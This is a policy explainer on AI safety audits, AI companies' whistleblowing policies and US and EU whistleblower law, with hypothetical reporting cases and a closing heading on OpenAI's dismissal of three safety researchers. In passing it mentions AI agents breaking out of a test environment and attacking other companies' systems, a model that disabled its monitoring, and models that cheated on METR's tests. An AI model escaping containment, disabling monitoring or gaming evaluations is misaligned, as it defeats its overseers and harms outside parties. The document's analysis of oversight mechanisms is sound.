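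Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are less strict, and would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says she may go ahead without Obernolte. If Anthropic lobbies for the new version, Bullock will have been too pessimistic.

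### Requiring audits before standards exist

The argument for delaying a legal requirement is that auditors would have no agreed standards to apply. Nobody has settled how much help with biological weapons makes a model too dangerous, or how well a company must monitor its own AI agents. A sudden increase in demand would also worsen the shortage of qualified auditors and could bring in firms whose main skill is paperwork.

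A bad audit could also be worse than none if it gives a dangerous company official approval. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think regulators cannot reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They warn that under Amodei's proposal, companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, paying auditors more or choosing them better wouldn't solve the problem, because even an honest expert could pass a dangerous model.

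Supporters of early audits can reply that standards usually develop through practice. METR, for example, tested models that cheated and learned how much its results depend on how it treats cheating. Voluntary audits also tend to miss the companies that most need them, since a careless developer is less likely to invite auditors. A legal requirement would make every competitor pay for audits, so a careful company would not fall behind by paying for a thorough one.

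Some audits don't need an agreed definition of safety. An auditor could have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters by checking whether they worked as described, without deciding how much risk was acceptable. An auditor could also find out whether OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, as its own framework requires. The UK institute couldn't test GPT-5.5's final safeguards because it lacked time or access, which a law could require companies to provide.

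On balance, legislators should require this kind of audit now and postpone any requirement that an auditor certify a model as safe. The regulator should choose and pay the auditors, and an audit should not protect the company from lawsuits. Auditors could then report what they found and what they could not determine, without having to pretend they could rule out a catastrophe.

The rules would also have to be easy to change. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Anthropic's draft would have left it to Congress to tighten the rules, and Congress has yet to pass a federal AI law. A better bill would let a regulator update the standards as auditors learn what they can reliably check, and would let Illinois start its audits in 2028 whether or not the federal system is ready.

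## What do AI companies' whistleblowing policies promise?

Some AI companies now publicly promise to protect employees who report problems. An employee may already know about a problem that an auditor would take months to find, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, after a scandal over agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025.

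### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies often pay staff partly in equity that vests over several years, meaning that employees gradually earn the right to keep it. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had an exit agreement that forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

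Sam Altman apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But according to a Vox account quoted by the blogger Hasnain, Kwon had signed a letter telling people to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. Gizmodo reported that Altman's signature was also on some of the equity documents and that some employees had only a week to decide.

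OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The company may never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to act. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

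- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

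The last principle is the most demanding for a company because it lets employees publish the company's confidential information if they decide its internal process has failed. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI (2026) published the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. The general definition of who is covered does not mention former employees, which is odd because the scandal was about people who were leaving. A European appendix also protects former employees, job applicants and suppliers where EU law requires it.

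OpenAI divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and treats them quite differently. Misconduct includes breaking the law or company policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include unsafe model behaviour, gaps in testing, and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework. In both categories, good faith requires only a reasonable belief, so the policy still protects an employee who turns out to be wrong.

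OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the security investigators. OpenAI prefers them to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, but they can go to Compliance instead. They can also report either kind of concern through the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, but can ask them follow-up questions through the service.

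OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, check for conflicts of interest and assign an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The reporter should normally get an update within 30 days. OpenAI may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

At OpenAI, Compliance and people who know the subject review safety concerns. They ask whether the right decision-makers have acted on enough information, and they can pass the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. They can also conclude that OpenAI has already made a business or policy decision with the appropriate people involved. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline for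 finishing the review.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, because whether a model is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgement, and an investigator looking for wrongdoing may be the wrong person to decide. But this means the concerns most specific to AI get the weaker procedure.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, which it defines broadly enough to include isolating someone or cutting their responsibilities. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wanted to punish someone would probably describe the punishment as one of those.

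OpenAI employees can report to a regulator, the police, Congress or another public authority without telling the company first. The policy does not name journalists or outside evaluators as permitted recipients, and OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. This limit became contentious in October 2026. Three dismissed safety researchers said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out or working with outsiders, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

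OpenAI's policy has grown from three pages to 13 since October 2024. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had objected that the older version gave too much control to the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI credits the new version with giving Compliance a central role, creating a separate category for safety concerns, and adding deadlines and country-specific rules. By AIWI's count, OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the recommendations arrived, so it's hard to know how much difference they made.

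AIWI also found that the policy had no appeal process and no separate route for accusations against senior leaders, and that its promises were not legally enforceable beyond what the law already requires. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it. An employee who relied only on the policy might have no case in court.

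### Anthropic's partial policy

Anthropic's policy covers only suspected non-compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is why AIWI calls it partial. Other misconduct and violations of law fall under internal policies that Anthropic had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

Anthropic's policy is for employees and board members, though AIWI thinks it may also cover research partners and evaluation organisations. People covered by the policy can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (then Jared Kaplan), or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. Anthropic says it considers these internal reports legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI was unsure which law it meant. Anthropic also promised to use internal and external reviews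 to monitor whether it was following the policy. No other frontier company had publicly done the same.

In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised whistleblowing policy that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The revision also aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pause pledge.

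Employees can report non-compliance only with promises the company has made. For example, missing a nonbinding goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is not obviously non-compliance. When Anthropic weakens its framework, it also narrows what its staff can report as a breach. OpenAI's category of safety concerns avoids this problem because it lets employees report a danger even if no rule has been broken.

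### An engineer finds a missing test

Suppose a company's safety framework requires a test for biological weapons risk before release. An engineer can't find any record that anyone ran it on the released model and suspects that a senior manager skipped it to meet the launch date.

At OpenAI, the engineer could raise this in an ordinary launch discussion, but the manager would then know who was asking. The Integrity Line is safer, but if only four people can see the test records, a detailed report will reveal that one of them wrote it. A vaguer report would protect the engineer better, but OpenAI warns that it may not be able to investigate a report that lacks detail.

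Compliance then has to decide how to classify the report. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. The engineer knows that the test is missing but can only guess whether the manager intended a violation.

If Compliance treats the report as misconduct, an investigator will look for the test records and interview people. If it treats the report as a safety concern, it will ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The manager may well have been the right person to approve the release, so Compliance could close the matter without finding out whether anyone ran the test.

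The engineer can make this less likely by describing the missing test as a possible breach of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI treats even an unintentional violation of the law as misconduct. This works only if the test is in OpenAI's SB 53 framework, and the company's dispute with the Midas Project suggests that it might argue about which document applies.

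Even a formal investigation could stall near the end. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome and any discipline. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case but does not say who the appropriate manager is when the accused is near the top of the company. If the engineer thinks the outcome is wrong, the engineer's remaining option is an outside authority such as California's attorney general.

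An engineer at Anthropic would first have to confirm that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the test, and could ask informally. If only an internal launch checklist requires it, the unpublished policies would probably govern the report, and outsiders cannot tell what would happen next.

If the Responsible Scaling Policy does require the test, the report would by default go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer would understand the problem immediately and have no reason to sort it into a weaker category, which is an advantage over OpenAI's system. But the officer may have taken part in the release decision, or may work closely with the manager. Reports about the officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive. If Dario decided to skip the test, neither recipient would look independent. The additional channels in the March revision may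 help, and the engineer could also talk to METR's embedded staff, who can publish without Anthropic's approval.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the survey answers

In late January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. All three had made some details public, however. In a 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found that Google's and Meta's codes of conduct describe ways to raise concerns and forbid retaliation. Meta's code also refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which the institute could not find publicly. xAI has said that its employees can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba has a short provision on whistleblowing in its code of ethics, but the institute found no public policy from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

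The Future of Life Institute also sent companies a questionnaire. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, but four companies gave fairly detailed answers, which the institute published. OpenAI described its 2024 policy, and Anthropic had not yet published a policy at the time.

| Question | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of five kinds of concern does the policy cover? | Four; not misleading outsiders about what a model can do | One: violations of law | All five | All five |
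| Can people report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection, and confidentiality for named reports | Yes, but no technical protection specified | Same as OpenAI | Yes, with technical protection |
| Does the policy protect reports to outsiders when internal channels fail? | Fully | Only reports to a regulator | Fully | Fully |
| What does it specify about retaliation? | Penalties for those responsible | Neither penalties nor a procedure | Penalties and an investigation procedure | Penalties and an investigation procedure |

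All four companies said the people handling reports could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. None said its policy set out compensation, reinstatement or any other concrete remedy for a victim of retaliation. An employee fired in retaliation would therefore know that the company might discipline the manager responsible, but not what remedy to expect.

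These answers need some caution because the companies were assessing their own policies. OpenAI claimed full protection for outside reporting when answering a question that mentioned regulators, journalists and civil society groups. In an accompanying note, it said its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies, which is considerably narrower. Google said it had a public whistleblowing policy and linked to its code of conduct, but the institute did not accept the code as such a policy.

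Google described the strongest timetable. It said it would acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and that the whistleblower could go to senior leaders or regulators if it missed a deadline. OpenAI and xAI had no deadlines at the time. If Google's answer is accurate, its policy sets a stronger timetable than the policy OpenAI published in 2026. However, Google has not published its policy, so outsiders cannot read the conditions attached to it.

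The survey also covered contracts that might discourage people from speaking. OpenAI said it had no non-disparagement clauses except where a person and the company had each agreed not to criticise the other. That comes close to what the Right to Warn letter called for on criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could still prevent some public disclosures.

### Publishing what happened to the reports

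A good policy may still fail in practice, so AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to the industry, defines three levels of transparency. A company at Level 0 says only that it has a policy, perhaps with a hotline number. At Level 1 it publishes the policy. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as how many reports it received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation, and how many reporters later left the company. When Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, no AI company had reached Level 2, although Anthropic had informally given METR some information about how staff used its system.

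A low number of reports can be a bad sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Employees probably use a reporting system more when they trust it, so a company that announces only two reports may have staff who are afraid to report. The word "resolved" is also ambiguous. At OpenAI, it could mean that Compliance decided the right people had already considered a safety concern.

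Figures on what happened to people who reported concerns would be more informative. Suppose 10% of a company's staff normally leave each year, and ten of the 40 people who reported concerns under their own names leave within a year. At the normal rate, about four would leave, and the chance of ten or more leaving would be about one in 200. The board would have good reason to ask why they left, though the figures wouldn't prove retaliation, because people worried about their employer's safety practices may leave by choice. The figures couldn't include people who stayed anonymous, and in a small company even the totals might help colleagues guess who had reported.

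Evidence from finance suggests that internal reporting can be risky. According to figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cited by AIWI, about three-quarters of the people who received the SEC's whistleblower awards had reported internally first, compared with 95% of those in the retaliation cases it documented. These are different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different, but if both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC. A higher risk is plausible because an employer cannot punish a report it doesn't know about.

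AIWI's interviews with current and former AI company insiders found that many did not know or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. In its anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues. A company could check whether this is true by surveying its own staff anonymously, and it could publish the results. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% already published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

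### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Companies say they restrict disclosures mainly to protect trade secrets. When OpenAI (2026) announced its new policy, it distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It said its confidentiality agreements would still forbid revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology matters to American national security. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

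Companies have reason to worry about what staff might disclose. An engineer who published a model's weights to show that a test was missing could do far more harm than the missing test. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says executives also fear that their companies would become unmanageable if staff could release anything they like and call it whistleblowing. But an engineer can usually report a missing test to a regulator without revealing how the model works.

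Companies also want to protect the privacy of the people involved. After the October dismissals, OpenAI said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold an investigator's file, which may name the person who reported, witnesses and someone wrongly accused. A company can still publish annual totals if the numbers are large enough that no individual can be identified.

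Neither reason justifies keeping the policy itself secret. As AIWI points out, a whistleblowing policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. Another company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, responded to the campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

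## What does the law protect when an AI company employee reports a danger?

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that their employer broke the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI company employees come from legal conduct. A company that runs a powerful new model internally without testing it may be taking a serious risk, but it usually breaks no law. If it fires an employee for telling a regulator, the employee may have no legal claim.

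Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as an example. An employee who realised beforehand that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test environment could not have been sure of legal protection for warning the government. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it doesn't cover private-sector workers, who have to rely on laws written for particular kinds of wrongdoing.

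### Securities law and California's general statute

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders or a breach of securities rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC and entitles them to a share of any large penalty that results. SEC rules also forbid companies to use contracts to stop people from reporting to the agency.

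These laws help an AI company employee only if the danger also involves misleading investors. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026. If it told shareholders that it tested every model before internal use, an engineer who knew of one used without testing could report the statement as misleading. If it told them nothing about internal testing, the engineer's securities complaint would be weak. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the SEC has settled cases against two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. Those cases were about false marketing, and the SEC did not have to show that the AI was dangerous.

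California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report violations of any federal, state or local law. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and can report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The statute also protects employees whose job includes making such reports, and those whose employer merely suspects them of having made one. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the statute does not protect contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

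SB 53 made the general statute more useful by turning parts of a company's safety framework into legal duties. Any employee in California, including one with no safety role, can now use that statute to report that a large developer ignored its framework, failed to report a critical safety incident, or misled the public about catastrophic risk.

### SB 53's protection for safety staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lets some employees report dangers even when no law has been broken. It calls these employees "covered employees" and defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

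It is unclear how many people this includes. In this part of the law, critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to a loss of property, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks that anyone working on information security might qualify. On a narrow reading, only staff who work specifically on catastrophic risks would qualify. The courts may have to decide, but companies will have to interpret the law first, because they must notify covered employees of their rights. An employee whom the company doesn't notify could still claim protection, but might not know to do so.

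A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident also applies. The institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage it causes.

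An employee's warning still meets the threshold more easily than a company's incident report, because the employee can report a risk before any harm occurs. California decided that the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident. But a covered employee who had warned the state in advance could have argued that agents able to break into other companies' systems might foreseeably cause a billion dollars in damage. That argument is reasonable, but not many people would want to risk their job on it.

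Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives companies' incident reports. A covered employee who reported a danger there might lose SB 53's protection if the danger involved no violation of law.

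Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. The monthly updates are a useful addition to OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for finishing a review of a safety concern.

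The institute points out that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who honestly reports a poorly supported suspicion has therefore used the channel correctly, but may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

An employee who sues has a fairly favourable burden of proof. The employee has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment, even if it was not the main one. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. For example, if it fired an engineer three weeks after a report and blamed missed deadlines, it would want written warnings from before the report. A plausible explanation that a manager came up with afterwards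 would probably not be enough.

Employees can seek damages, court orders and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A judge can grant temporary relief early in the case, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. That relief stays in force while the company appeals. Early relief matters because a lawsuit can take years, and few people can wait that long to get their job back.

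The state's own penalties deter retaliation much less than a lawsuit by the employee does. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation applies to its publication and reporting duties, while the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, according to the institute. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. The institute thinks that a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Outside evaluators get no protection either, even for taking part in a government investigation. If a company cut off METR's access because METR had given evidence to the attorney general, SB 53 would give METR no claim. The law also does not mention former employees or relatives,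 and couples who both work in AI are common in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### New York's broader law

New York already had a better general statute, Section 740 of its Labor Law. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as reports of illegal acts. It sets no minimum number of casualties, and the institute notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Workers normally have to try to alert their employer before they go to a public body.

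In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, she named several laws she might enforce, including the state's data security law, the federal anti-hacking statute and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act.

All of these require a violation. If a contractor reports a dangerous but lawful deployment, section 740 may protect the contractor, but James has no power to act on the deployment. California has the same problem. Its attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks, according to the institute. Such a report could still start an investigation that turns up a violation, or show legislators what to regulate.

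Other states have made less progress. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House objected to the entire bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office presents the bill as a response to severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage AI workers from talking to the federal government.

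S. 1792 would protect reports of two things. One is an "AI security vulnerability," which means any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. An engineer could report that a model's weights were on a badly protected server without having to show that anyone had broken a law or was likely to die.

An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part would close most of the gap in current law. But it requires a poor response as well as a danger, so an employee who went to a regulator before managers had time to react might not qualify. Because a breach of state law doesn't count by itself, someone reporting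 a violation of SB 53 would still rely mainly on California's statutes.

The extent of this protection would depend on how courts interpreted "substantial and specific." Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. But in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and that speculative dangers do not qualify. An engineer who reported that a particular model had disabled its monitoring last week would have a good case, but one who reported that the whole industry was heading for disaster would have a much weaker one, however well informed they were.

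The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so it would not help an unpaid evaluator such as METR if a company cut off its access. It is also unclear whether an AI company would count as the employer of a contractor paid by a staffing agency.

Covered people could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report internally to a supervisor or to someone with authority to deal with the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list.

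Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department did not decide it within 180 days. The burden of proof is essentially the same as in SB 53. A successful whistleblower would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer on $300,000 a year who was out of work for two years would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. Equity can be worth more than salary at an AI company. The bill does not mention it, but a court could probably include it in compensation.

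A whistleblower must complain to the Department of Labor before filing a lawsuit under the bill. The Legal 500 highlights the six years allowed for the lawsuit, but the complaint follows the procedure of an aviation safety law, which normally sets a limit of 90 days. Someone who spent four months looking for a new job before calling a lawyer might therefore be too late. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill.

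The bill S. 1792 would bar contracts from waiving the rights it grants, and would bar companies from forcing whistleblowers into arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so it can keep both the retaliation and the original danger out of public view. Under the bill, OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped a former employee from reporting a danger to Congress. It might still have stopped them from criticising the company in public, because the bill grants no right to public criticism.

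The bill has made little progress. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in June 2025 to support it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they argued that insiders often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

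In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure is quick, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in covering another bill. The Legal 500 reported on 5 November that Grassley's bill was still pending, so the attempt seems to have failed. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Half of the original sponsors were Democrats, so the change of majority won't necessarily hurt its chances.

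### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extended this protection to people who report breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. According to Kodama and Chen, the directive applies only to people whose contracts are governed by EU law, so it could protect a researcher in Paris but not a colleague in San Francisco.

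The Directive protects more people than any of the American laws. It covers contractors, former workers, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of someone else's report. If a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court will presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had a proper reason.

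It can also protect people who go to the press. A worker can make a breach public if an authority has failed to take appropriate action, normally within three months. They can do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

The Directive still requires a breach. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it, which could protect someone who reports a company for exploiting a loophole. It would not protect someone who reports a danger that no rule addresses.

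The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The information doesn't have to reveal a breach, and the promise covers anyone who learned it through work for the company. But companies make this promise to the regulator, so a contractor who lost their job for reporting a risk might not be able to sue the company for breaking it.

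Workers can report to the European AI Office through an online tool. The tool was already open in January 2026, when Kodama and Chen described it, but the Directive's protection did not apply to reports of AI Act breaches until months later.

### A contractor reports an untested model

Suppose an AI company pays a self-employed contractor to look for dangerous behaviour in its models. The contractor learns that the company is internally using a new model that it hasn't tested for dangerous abilities. No law requires the tests, and the company has never promised to run them. The contractor reasonably believes that this creates a substantial and specific danger, and that managers have ignored it. The contractor tells a regulator, then a private evaluator that has no agreement with the company, and finally a journalist.

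| Law or commitment | Regulator | Private evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | No, unless the company misled investors | No | No |
| California's general statute | No; the contractor is not an employee and there is no violation | No | No |
| SB 53 | No; the contractor is not an employee | No | No |
| New York's section 740 | Probably, if New York law applies and the contractor first tried to alert the company | No | No |
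| S. 1792, if it becomes law | Yes | No | No |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Probably not, because there is no breach | No | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU Code of Practice | The company has promised not to retaliate, but the contractor may be unable to sue | No | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the Code refers to "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities. A company would say this covers only reports to the authorities, which is how Kodama and Chen read it. The contractor would ask what "publishing" adds in that case.

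Some of the answers would be different if the facts changed slightly. SB 53 would protect a member of the company's safety staff in California who made the same report to the attorney general, provided the danger was catastrophic. If the company had promised the tests in its SB 53 framework, any of its employees in California could report the broken promise.

The later conversations could also weaken the protection for the first one. Under S. 1792, the contractor might show that the report to the regulator contributed to the company's decision to end the contract. The company could reply that it would have ended the contract anyway because the contractor gave confidential information to a journalist, which would often be true and easy to prove. Kodama and Chen recommend talking to a lawyer before reporting, and many whistleblowing lawyers offer free consultations.

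None of these laws clearly protects employees who report a danger to a private evaluator, which is odd because the evaluator may understand an untested model better than a regulator does. The Right to Warn letter asked companies to allow such reports. Anthropic's staff can talk to METR's embedded team, but only because the company permits it.

### Objections to wider protection

Companies also worry that reports to the government could expose trade secrets, since an engineer may attach documents that describe how a model works. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report with other parts of government.

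S. 1792 is weaker on confidentiality. It would let a worker take a report to any of the 535 members of Congress, but it has no rules for how they should handle confidential material. That could hurt whistleblowers too, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts of reporting, so a company could argue that someone who used trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law had lost the bill's protection. Congress should extend the immunity to such reports and create a secure way to make them.

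The security objection is similar, but concerns reports that would help an attacker, such as by explaining how to get past a model's safeguards or steal its weights. That risk is a good reason to control who receives such a report, but not to let a company punish the person who made it, since the weakness would still be there. Companies that worry about espionage should want employees to report unprotected weights, and S. 1792 specifically protects those who do.

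Companies may also fear claims made in bad faith. An employee who expects to be fired for poor performance could file a safety report first and then call the firing retaliation. The burden of proof would make this tactic more effective, because the company would need clear and convincing evidence of its real reason. As a result, companies will sometimes keep or pay someone they had good grounds to fire.

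This drawback is real but seems acceptable. The company controls the personnel records, and a company that documents poor performance as it happens should usually be able to meet the burden of proof. The employee still has to show a reasonable belief in the danger, and temporary orders under SB 53 do not stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. Unlike the SEC's programme, S. 1792 offers no reward for reporting, so employees have less to gain from inventing a claim. Congress could also copy the EU, which requires its member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

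These objections are no reason to exclude contractors, who may have seen the same documents as employees and are no more likely to lie about them. They have more force against protecting disclosures to the press, because nobody can take back a published secret. But the US government accepts some of this risk with its own staff. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. The EU's conditions for going public would be a reasonable compromise for AI companies. They give the authorities the first chance to act, but someone who had told a regulator about an untested model could eventually go public if the regulator did nothing.

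## What has happened to AI company employees who raised concerns?

American law gives little protection to employees who discuss a danger with a private evaluator. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after looking into contacts with an outside safety researcher. The three believe they were fired for pressing too hard on safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

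### From a proposal to a leak inquiry

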